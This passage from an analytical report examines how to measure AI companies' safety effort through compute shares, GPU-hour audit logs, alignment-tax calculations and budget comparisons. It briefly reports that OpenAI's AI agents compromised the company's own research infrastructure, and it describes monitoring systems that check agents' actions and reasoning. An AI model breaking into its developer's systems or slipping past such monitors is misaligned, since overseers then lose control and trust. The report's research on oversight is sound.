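According to IT之家, this estimate is conservative because Anthropic excluded work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. Excluding the mixed work could lower the figure considerably. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, 6 on safety alone and 10 on mixed projects. Under Anthropic's rule it would report 6%. If it counted half of each mixed project it would report 11%, and if it counted all of them, 16%. The press reports don't include a figure for Anthropic's mixed work, but it could easily be larger than the 6%, since much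 of what makes models behave well also makes them better products.

Anthropic's rule therefore gives something like a minimum for safety's share of its research compute, and is a poor basis for saying that the other 94% does nothing for safety.

Monitoring is another borderline case. IT之家 reports that a system at Anthropic checks the actions of the company's AI agents before they happen, and that in August it handled more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A company could classify the compute used for these checks as safety, as internal tools, or as part of the research the agents were doing, and the choice would change its safety share.

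Anthropic published a second percentage, about 12%, and press reports disagree about whether it measures safety's share of compute. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research, meaning work done by AI agents, made up 12% of all research compute. IT之家 reports that safety made up 12% of the compute within AI-driven research. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of compute was twice as large in Anthropic's AI-driven research as in its research overall.

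EconoTimes is probably right, because one use Anthropic suggested for such data was to limit the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need to measure that share first. Even if it is right, the 6% and the 12% can't simply be added, because both include any safety research done by agents. Together they could cover anything from 12% to 18% of research compute.

A single week is also a short period for a company whose largest jobs can take months. Safety's share can change even when safety researchers are doing the same work. If safety uses 6 units out of 100 and the company starts a training run that takes another 50, safety's share falls to 4%. If instead a run using 30 of the 100 units ends and nothing replaces it, the share rises to 8.6%. Anthropic's 6% may be typical of its year, or it may depend heavily on what else was running in mid-July.

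Anthropic treats these measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. The 6% figure is the company's own estimate, which outside evaluators do not yet monitor. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor figures like this one, check safety practices and report incidents.

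### Dividing by research or by everything

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. Converting it into a share of total compute requires one more number:

safety's share of total compute = safety's share of research compute × research's share of total compute

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Gan, its accounts show that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of that year went to uses other than serving paying customers.

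The other 73% includes more than research. In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. If research and model development used 60% of the total, safety research would be 0.06 × 0.60, or 3.6% of all compute. If they used the whole 73%, safety research would be 4.4%.

This small difference could determine whether a company meets a legal minimum. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies start by using at least 5% of their compute for safety research. Anthropic's 6% appears to meet that requirement, but 3.6% and 4.4% don't. A slightly more generous rule for mixed projects would bring Anthropic back to at least 5%.

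The conversion is rough because it multiplies a share of compute by a share of dollars, and the price of a chip-hour can vary widely with the chip's age and the contract. If research took 60% of spending but used chips that cost 25% more per hour than the company's other chips, it would account for only 55% of the chip time, and safety's share would fall from 3.6% to 3.3%. The periods also differ, since the spending figures end in June and the 6% is from July.

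A 73% share for research seems plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that research made up about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. But a year later the split between research and serving customers was about even, so it wouldn't be safe to apply the 2024 share to another company in 2026.

The two shares can also make the same change look very different. Dean and Larsen illustrate their plan to slow AI development with two invented sets of accounts, from before and after companies limit capability research.

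| Use of compute | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Research that does little for capability | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The small remainder is compute that serves customers and also feeds back into training.) If we count the second row as safety research, which is generous, safety's share of total compute rises from 4% to 11%, a little under threefold. Its share of research compute rises more than sixfold, from 5.9%, which is very close to Anthropic's real figure, to 37%. Much of that increase comes from the cut in capability research. If the company had made the cut without adding any safety research, safety's share of research compute would still have tripled, to 17%.

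Both denominators are valid. Safety's share of research compute better shows how a company balances safety against other research, and it doesn't change just because a product becomes popular. Safety's share of total compute shows what the company gives up by using chip time for safety that it could have sold to customers. If a company published both shares, along with the totals in chip-hours, readers could tell whether a change in either share came from safety compute or from the denominator.

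Money is a third possible denominator. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, so Anthropic's 6% share of compute doesn't measure how far the company is from that target. If a research budget were 70% compute and 30% staff, and safety took 6% of the compute and 20% of the staff, it would take about 10% of the budget. It would be normal for safety's share of the budget to exceed its share of compute if, as Anthropic maintains, safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

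### Logging and auditing GPU-hours

Others can trust the percentages companies publish only if someone can trace them back to particular jobs on particular chips. In November 2026 Dean and Larsen described a way to do this, in which each company would keep a database of all its compute, with an entry for every workload.

Suppose a researcher runs an experiment on 64 chips for ten hours. The company would log 640 GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, the person responsible, and the code and datasets used. The entry would also link to the AI agent that started the experiment, if one did, and to any further jobs or agents the experiment started. These links matter more as agents do more of the research, since a single instruction from a person can now lead to hundreds of jobs.

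Entries for serving customers would include the account, the model and the number of tokens, and state whether the company later trained on the results. They would also include the text of the exchange, unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep it. The company would log its internal use of models in much the same way, and link those entries to any research jobs that resulted. It would link each monitoring entry to the work being monitored, which would help an auditor decide how to classify the monitoring.

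The company would then convert all the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Otherwise a safety team given old chips could appear better supplied than it is. Suppose the safety team uses 100,000 hours on the A100 while capability researchers use 900,000 hours on the H800, which has about three times the peak speed. Safety's share is 10% of the hours but only 3.6% after weighting. The right weight depends on the job, because peak speed matters less for some work, such as generating text. If the H800 were only twice as fast for a given job, safety's share would be 5.3%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion ratios they use, so that readers can at least redo the calculation.

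Next, the company would use both AI and human judgment to classify each workload, counting mixed projects as capability work. It would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines, time lost to breakdowns, and new equipment not yet in use. In the example, idle chips make up 7% of the total. Leaving them out of the denominator would raise a 4% safety share to 4.3%, a minor change compared with the others.

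Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks that gives the overall allocation, the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as doing little for capability. The company would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

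A sample of 30 can reveal a good deal. If projects accounting for a tenth of this compute really belonged under capability research, the chance that at least one of them would appear is

1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

If they accounted for only a hundredth, the chance would be 26%. But a year of fortnightly reports with fresh samples would include 780 draws, so even this smaller error would almost certainly show up at least once. This assumes that readers could recognise a misclassified project from its description, which is doubtful for borderline cases.

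An outside auditor would check each report. Dean and Larsen believe the basic version of their method wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to mislead. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then.

A 6% error may be small enough for enforcing a limit on capability research but too large for measuring safety research. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% for capability research might be using 21%. That would seriously breach a 15% limit but would still be far below the 64% in the original accounts. A company reporting 4% for safety research might be doing none. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, the 4% could be off by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The first interpretation seems more natural, because the auditor's main worry is compute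 that the company has miscategorized or left out.

The plan has the general weaknesses of any accounting system. Some activity may take place outside the records, staff may describe work misleadingly, and a company's leaders may not know everything that goes on below them. Dean and Larsen's main answer is legal liability. Companies could first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial disclosures, where false statements have heavier consequences. Executives who have to sign such a statement would probably have their staff check it first. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and are "not very confident in any given detail".

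Lifland argues that regulators would need this kind of accounting for nearly every rule meant to slow AI development, including rules that don't mention compute. For instance, a company might promise to wait before letting a new model do the company's research. An auditor who could see only some of the company's chips couldn't tell whether the model was already working on the others. If Lifland is right, companies may keep these records for reasons unrelated to measuring alignment effort. Calculating safety's share would then take little extra work, though the records would still need a separate category for alignment.

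### What weekly data showed at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures from the summer of 2026 give an idea of what outsiders could learn from regular reports. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. On 7 August it added restrictions for a class of models called Astra, because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities.

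OpenAI reports that in the following week the amount of chip capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, but they are enough to work out something that it didn't state. Let A be Astra's allocation before the change and O the allocation to other models. Then

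0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra had roughly a quarter of the analysed compute before the restrictions and about 11% afterwards, and the total fell by only about 2%. Someone who had heard only that OpenAI had cut work on its most worrying models by more than half could easily have assumed that the company was doing much less reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's interpretation is that researchers moved some of their training and experiments to models that the new rules didn't cover. People at the company also reported finding other uses for the chips. One week of data isn't enough to rule out that some of the other work would have grown anyway, but substitution is to be expected. Anthropic states in its filing that its demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply, and a company in that position is unlikely to leave chips unused for long. Restricting one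 kind of capability research therefore won't produce more safety research unless the company decides to use the freed chips for it. OpenAI's breakdown by model can't show whether OpenAI did so, because a safety experiment on another model and an attempt to make that model better at coding would both count as "other".

The preceding weeks show how quickly safety's share can change. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra-class compute in the analysis went to testing safety and security improvements. If Astra had about a quarter of the analysed compute throughout that time, these tests alone used more than an eighth of the total. That would be a high share compared with Anthropic's estimate, although reinforcement learning is only one part of research. OpenAI ran these tests in response to an emergency, after its agents had broken into its own systems, so the high share is not in itself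 a sign of a careful company.

The shutdown would also have raised the share by sharply reducing OpenAI's total compute for reinforcement learning. If a company's research compute falls from 100 units to 80 while its safety work stays at 6, safety's share rises from 6% to 7.5%. Anthropic's one-week estimate ends on the day OpenAI shut down its training service. If both companies had published figures for that week and the next, OpenAI's could have jumped while Anthropic's stayed the same, and readers would have learned little about the companies' long-term priorities from the comparison. An average over several months, published with the weekly figures, would be much harder to misread.

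### How well the share works as a unit

Weighted GPU-hours are easier to add across companies than percentages. If one company uses 6% of 1,000 units for safety and another uses 20% of 100, the first does three times as much safety computing as the second, and the combined share is 7.3%. Calculating an industry total would require each company's total compute, which companies tend to treat as a commercial secret.

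Safety's share of compute is better for comparing model generations than any count of hours, labels or people. Those counts tend to shrink relative to training compute, while a share can stay level because its numerator and denominator both grow with the company's supply of chips. However, the work that a given share covers has changed. In 2023 safety researchers used compute mainly for experiments. By the summer of 2026 agents at the leading companies were using compute to do research work themselves, so the same 6% covered some of the thinking as well as the experiments.

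Public observability is this measure's weakest point. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they can't see what the chips are used for. Gan notes that a cloud provider that owns the machines can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. For now, the public depends on what companies choose to release, and Anthropic's 6% figure covers only one company for one week.

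Attributing compute to safety is no easier than attributing the other units, but the logs would make disagreements more productive. Two people who disagree about whether interpretability research counts as safety could each calculate a share from the same entries and see how much their disagreement changes it. If the company published a percentage without the logs, they could only argue about the definition.

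Nobody has shown how a company's safety share relates to the safety of its models. The Superalignment team's complaints suggest that too little compute can hold research back, but Anthropic's nine agents closed most of the gap on their alignment problem with about $18,000 of computing, a tiny sum for a large company. The share is more informative when it is very low, because a company that uses 0.1% of its compute for safety can't be running many safety agents or large safety experiments, however many people it employs.

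## The extra compute a safe model costs

The *alignment tax* is what a developer gives up in performance, compute or time by making a model safe. When the cost is in compute, it can be expressed as a ratio:

tax = (compute a safe model needs) / (compute an unsafe model needs) − 1

A developer can measure the extra compute by training one model with a safety method and one without it until both reach the same performance, then comparing the compute each used. If the safe model needs 1.2 times as much, the alignment tax is 20%. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which projects count as safety work.

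Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is any loss of performance on a task, the development tax is spending on staff, labels and compute, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Its final training runs used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training, so most of that cost was probably people and experiments. Labels, red-team hours and fine-tuning FLOPs belong to the development tax, while the ratio above measures the performance tax.

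### Converting lost performance into compute

Researchers already value improvements to models in this way. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues define the *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique applied after pre-training. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the technique. Then they estimate C′, the training compute an ordinary model would need to match the improved one. The gain is C′/C. If a technique improves performance as much as training with five times the compute would, its gain is 5.

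A safety method that harms performance has a gain below 1. With a gain of 0.8, the safe model performs like an ordinary model trained with 80% of its compute. Restoring the lost performance takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the compute, a tax of 25%. This conversion assumes that the gain stays at 0.8 at the larger scale, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique's effect can change with scale.

Loss is the easiest kind of performance to convert into compute, though the result depends heavily on the scaling exponent. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, and a safety method raises loss by 1%, the developer needs 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22 times the compute to get back to the original loss.

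| Exponent | Extra compute needed to undo a 1% rise in loss |
|---|---|
| −0.02 | 64% |
| −0.05 | 22% |
| −0.10 | 10% |
| −0.20 | 5% |

The extra compute needed to undo a rise in loss also depends on the shape of the curve relating loss to compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, using the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. In an invented case where c is 1.5 and b is −0.2, a 1% rise from a total loss of 2.0 is 4% of the removable part, and undoing it takes 1.04^5 = 1.22 times the compute. After about a hundredfold increase in compute, the total loss is 1.7. A 1% rise is then 8.5% of the removable part, and undoing it takes 1.085^5 = 1.50 times the compute, so the extra compute has more than doubled as a share of training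 compute, from 22% to 50%.

Some methods may not produce a safe model no matter how much compute they use. The online topic page *alignment tax* describes this extreme as a choice between deploying an unaligned system and getting no benefit from AI, though it predicts a less severe outcome.

### Early results and the choice of benchmark

InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain depended almost entirely on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 for following instructions, as judged by human raters. They consider this too optimistic, since OpenAI had trained the model to do well on such ratings. The gain was above 130 on one test of truthfulness and two of summarisation, but there was no gain on many other language benchmarks.

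Some scores fell, and OpenAI only partly restored them by mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on sentence completion but still trailed it in reading comprehension and translation from French. The same training therefore imposed a small alignment tax on a customer who wanted translations and a large negative tax, meaning a net benefit, on one who wanted a helpful assistant.

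At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that the tax also depended on model size. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness made their small models much worse at a range of language tests. After the same training, their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This is a reason for caution about most published estimates of the tax, since outside researchers usually work with models far smaller than the leading companies' best.

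### Reasoning lost through safety training

Models trained to reason at length have since shown much larger losses. *Safety Tax* used s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and two sets of 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning. The researchers trained the model on each set for five passes, then tested it on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful prompts.

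| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added, though neither round of safety training took more than two GPU-hours. So a small development tax can come with a large performance tax. The averages are somewhat noisy because one of the three reasoning tests has only 30 questions, but accuracy on a 500-question mathematics test fell from 91.6% to 48.8% with DirectRefusal, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

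Studies like this report losses in points, and converting points into compute requires a guess about how quickly scores rise with compute. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, SafeChain's loss of 7.1 points corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in compute, and DirectRefusal's loss of 30.9 points corresponds to a factor of 35. If it adds only 10 points, the factors are 5.1 and about 1,200.

Other results are closer to zero. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-32B, by only one point on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The researchers suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, so they resembled DeepSeek-32B's own output. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied one alignment method to two base models. On a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.0 to 54.7 and Qwen2.5 7B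 from 82.2 to 65.5. Llama's general knowledge score barely changed, and both models became more truthful. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preference training left a 4-billion-parameter model's score on one task within five points of its starting value, slightly lowered its score on a second, and severely reduced its score on a third.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance, but Anthropic's larger models are counterexamples. The survey is more reliable on remedies, such as merging a model's parameters from before and after alignment, which reduce the tax but tend not to eliminate it.

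A definition can also hide a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts a drop in reasoning score as a tax and records zero when the score holds or rises. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the pre-trained model's score, so an improvement gives a negative tax. If ten models lose three points each and ten gain three, the average tax is 1.5 points under the *SAVeR²* rule and zero under subtraction.

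The measured tax also depends on the baseline. SafeChain lowered the s1.1 model's score by 7.1 points, but the model still scored more than 15 points higher than it had before reasoning training. A company that combined reasoning and safety training in one stage and compared only the scores before and after would report a negative tax.

### Taxes measured directly in compute

A few studies do the conversion themselves. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small group of parameters for biology. Articles labelled as biology can change only those parameters, which the developer deletes after training. The researchers also tested a weak filter, which removed biology articles from the training text, and a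 strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

They trained four ordinary models with 34 million to 254 million parameters and fitted curves relating loss to compute. They used these curves to work out how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach each altered model's loss, and they report the shortfall as a penalty. A 38% penalty means the altered model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 62% of the compute, so the tax is 1/0.62 − 1, or 61%.

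| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Implied tax | Penalty on subjects close to biology | Implied tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 5% | 5% | 38% | 61% |
| Weak filter | −10% | −9% | 7% | 8% |
| Strict filter | −15% | −13% | 67% | 203% |

The filters have a negative tax on general knowledge because the researchers kept total compute fixed, so the filtered models trained on more text about history and culture. The penalties on biology were 95% or more, but they don't count as a tax because the method is meant to cause them. A medical company might count them as one, since it would want much of that knowledge back. The models were tiny, so the percentages are better evidence that the tax can be measured than of how large it would be for a leading company.

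Raw loss can mislead about how much compute a safe model gives up. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that represents GPT-4's internal signals using a small selection from 16 million features, many of which people can interpret. When the researchers replaced the signals at one layer with the tool's reconstruction, the model kept 98.2% of its performance by a common measure, which compares the damage with that from deleting the signals altogether. But its loss was then the same as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Requiring the model to run through this more readable layer would therefore give up nine-tenths of the value of its pre-training compute.

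### Costs that recur whenever the model runs

A developer trains a model once but runs it for as long as people use it. Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute to train and 300 to run over its lifetime. If making the model safe adds 20% to training compute, the total rises by 20 units, or 5%, but if it adds 20% to the compute for running the model, the total rises by 60 units, or 15%.

Leike prefers to measure performance taxes in running compute. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model's single answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the extra compute is 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40%, which counts the original answer as well.)

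OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the best-known estimate of ongoing safety compute. It estimates that the company's expanded monitoring would use "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, the monitoring also covers all other tool use.

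The 20% compute cost of OpenAI's safety monitoring is an overhead on the inference it monitors, unlike the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised to superintelligence alignment in 2023. If monitored inference makes up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring takes another 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors.

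Monitoring that uses 20% as much compute as inference would add about 5% to the arithmetic in a reinforcement learning run, because writing responses is about a quarter of that arithmetic. It would add about 14% to the chip time of a run like Olmo 3's, where writing responses took 71% of the GPU-hours.

Monitoring also differs from research in that it needs more compute as the activity it checks increases, as do the classifiers that screen customers' requests. The compute overhead doesn't include other drawbacks of the same safeguards, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, which Leike would call a time-to-deployment tax.

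A safer model can take less compute to train but more to run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models at similar levels of capability, using a family trained across a hundredfold range of pre-training compute. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its written reasoning made misbehaviour easier to detect. OpenAI calls the extra inference compute a "monitorability tax". But the smaller model takes less compute to train, so whether the safer choice takes more compute overall depends on how much people use it. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

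### A tax that changes with capability

Each of these figures applies to one method at one scale. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt instead treats the required tax as a function of capability. For every level of a dangerous technology, some amount of safety investment would keep the risk acceptable. If safety and capability investment are measured in the same unit, such as dollars, the required tax at that level is the total safety investment needed divided by the total capability investment.

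Some problems have a lasting solution. Fire-resistant materials work in large buildings as well as small ones, so the required investment stops growing. If a solution takes 30 units of investment, the tax is 30% when capability investment has reached 100 units and 3% when it has reached 1,000. Computer security, by contrast, needs continuing investment because new systems bring new weaknesses. Many problems combine the two patterns, needing the most investment while people look for the main solution and a smaller amount permanently afterwards.

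Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, a developer that always spent 10% on safety might be safe for years, fall dangerously short during the peak, and later spend more than it needed to. The tax is broader than the compute ratio because it includes the research needed to find a solution. The tax also depends on how much risk people will accept, with a separate curve for each level of risk. For AI, these curves may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

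### Fixing the level of safety

The main objection to using the alignment tax as a measure is that a low tax can mean either efficient alignment or very little alignment. A developer that does no safety training has no alignment tax. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point after SafeChain training, but it still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the test prompts. A third model in the same study, LIMO-32B, lost eight points after SafeChain training and became slightly more harmful.

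A tax has to be stated at a fixed level of safety. The results in *Safety Tax* are enough to do this roughly. For each model, the table gives the smallest loss on GPQA among the tested versions that met a limit on harmful answers.

| Model | Tax if at most 31% of answers may be harmful | Tax if at most 10% may be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 7.1 points | 23.2 points |
| DeepSeek-32B | 15.2 points | 15.2 points |
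| LIMO-32B | 0 points | 14.6 points |

Aligning DeepSeek-32B no longer appears to take little compute, because training on SafeChain never brought it under either limit. LIMO-32B needs no extra compute at the looser limit because it met that limit without safety training. These figures come from only two training sets, so the true minimum could be well below them.

This reply works only for safety that people can measure, such as refusing harmful requests, and not yet for deception by capable agents. A limit strict enough for a chatbot may also be too loose for a more capable successor, so a tax measured at the same limit could fall from one generation to the next while the danger grew.

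Outsiders can rarely measure the alignment tax at a leading company, because they would need an otherwise identical model without the safety training. The tax also doesn't measure how much effort a company has made. If a team works for five years to cut a method's tax from 25% to 5%, more effort has produced a lower tax. Taxes on the same compute compound, so a 5% tax and a 20% tax together make 26%.

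The tax a developer can afford depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive for a company selling access to its models, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. AI systems that do alignment research don't have to compete for customers. If their work would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%.

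## Putting the measures on one scale and plotting them

Labels, testers' hours, salaries and chips all cost money, so dollars are the obvious common scale. The example here is an invented safety programme with quantities taken from real ones. It collects 162,000 preference labels, the size of Anthropic's 2022 data set, and uses 4,720 hours of red-teaming, the estimate for Anthropic's prototype classifiers. It employs 40 researchers, McAleese's 2025 count for Anthropic, and runs automated attacks for 700,000 A100-hours, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Each researcher also uses $600 of AI output a day, roughly the median at OpenAI, for 230 days.

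Dividing a company's compute spending by its chip-hours gives a price for chip time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, and its data centres have the power capacity of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running that many chips for a year gives 14.9 billion H100-hours at $3.36 each. But OpenAI keeps adding chips, and if its average stock in 2026 were twice as large, the price would be $1.68. The example uses $2.50 per H100-hour, and a third of that for the slower A100.

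Prices for people's time are harder to find. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its data workers earn, and Epoch AI can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The prices below for labels, testers and researchers are therefore assumptions.

| Input | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 162,000 | $5 (assumed) | $0.8 million |
| Red-teaming | 4,720 hours | $100 an hour (assumed) | $0.5 million |
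| Researchers | 40 FTEs | $500,000 a year (assumed) | $20.0 million |
| Automated red-teaming | 700,000 A100-hours | $0.83 an hour | $0.6 million |
| AI agents for researchers | 9,200 researcher-days | $600 a day | $5.5 million |
| Total | | | $27.4 million |

Salaries make up 73% of the total cost. The 700,000 GPU-hours cost about as much as one researcher. But the result depends heavily on the assumed prices. Comparing two responses as long as Olmo 3's, including the reasoning, would take a labeller about an hour and a half. At $100 an hour, each label would cost $150, and labels would rise from 3% of the programme's cost to almost half.

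### Company budgets and the one-third target

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's own projections, so it is the least certain.

| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
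| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | – | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

These budgets show how demanding it would be to give safety a third of the research budget, as Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024. Z.ai spent $255 million on research compute and its entire payroll. A third of that is $85 million, more than the $72 million payroll. Even with every employee working on safety, Z.ai would have had to give safety some compute to meet the target. The same is true of MiniMax, where a third would have been $63 million and the payroll was $48 million.

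Anthropic's figures require more guesswork. If safety had received 6% of research compute in 2025, the share Anthropic estimated for a week in 2026, that would have been about $250 million. Suppose half of the $2.9 billion in staff and other costs went on research staff. A third of the research budget would then be $1.85 billion, but safety compute plus the whole research payroll would come to only $1.7 billion. A target of a third of the research budget is therefore largely a target for compute, though it sounds like one for priorities in general.

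### When prices change

A series in dollars can rise or fall without any change in the work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes compute costs as plummeting because of more efficient chips and software, while total spending climbs because usage is growing faster. Suppose the price of an H100-hour falls 30% a year (an invented rate). A safety team that uses the same number of hours every year would show spending falling 30% a year, while a team that spends the same number of dollars would show no change, even though it gets about 43% more hours each year.

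| Year | Price of an H100-hour | Cost of 10 million hours | Hours that $25 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | $25.0 million | 10.0 million |
| 2 | $1.23 | $12.3 million | 20.4 million |
| 4 | $0.60 | $6.0 million | 41.6 million |

The first team appears to have shrunk by three-quarters although it does as much computing as before, and the second appears not to have grown although it does four times as much. Salaries, by contrast, may rise. At 10% a year, the cost of the 40 researchers would go from $20 million to $29 million in four years with no new hires.

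Economists deal with this by valuing every year's quantities at one year's prices, but the result depends on which year they choose. Suppose the programme keeps its 40 researchers while its compute grows from 1 million to 10 million H100-hours. At year-0 prices, its total cost doubles from $22.5 million to $45 million, while at year-4 prices it grows only 26%. The method also requires records of H100-hours and headcount, and outsiders who had those would have less need for a dollar figure.

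Accounting rules add another distortion. Axios points out that some of what companies spend now pays for data centre leases and power contracts they will use later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If a company counted cash as it went out, a safety team that used 5% of the data centre would cost about $1.9 billion in the first year and $45 million in each later year. If the company spread the upfront cost over five years, the team would cost $425 million a year over that period.

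At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, safety spending in dollars can rise even as safety becomes a lower priority. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure went from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At fourfold annual growth in compute spending, a safety budget that doubled every year would look generous on a chart of dollar totals, but its size relative to compute spending would halve each year.

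### Combining labour and compute

Adding dollars treats a dollar of salary and a dollar of chip time as interchangeable. Researchers who model AI progress usually multiply the inputs instead, because each is worth little without the other. In the model that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where software progress means the rate at which algorithms improve, and compute means what researchers have for experiments. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, and doubling compute alone by 37%.

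Labour here means how fast the staff work. If everyone at a company worked four times as fast with the same compute, its algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks hiring four times as many people would be much less useful than making the existing staff four times as fast, so putting headcount into the formula would overstate progress. He also finds exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible.

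That uncertainty would make an alignment index hard to use. Suppose labour doubles over three years and safety compute grows fourfold a year, or 64-fold in total.

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Growth of the index in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.7-fold |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 9.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 23-fold |

The form of the equation matters as well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general one, with a number σ for how easily compute can replace cognitive labour. Greenblatt's multiplication is the special case σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds progress back. With σ = 0.5 and weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the same growth in inputs gives

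1 / (0.55/2 + 0.45/64) = 3.5

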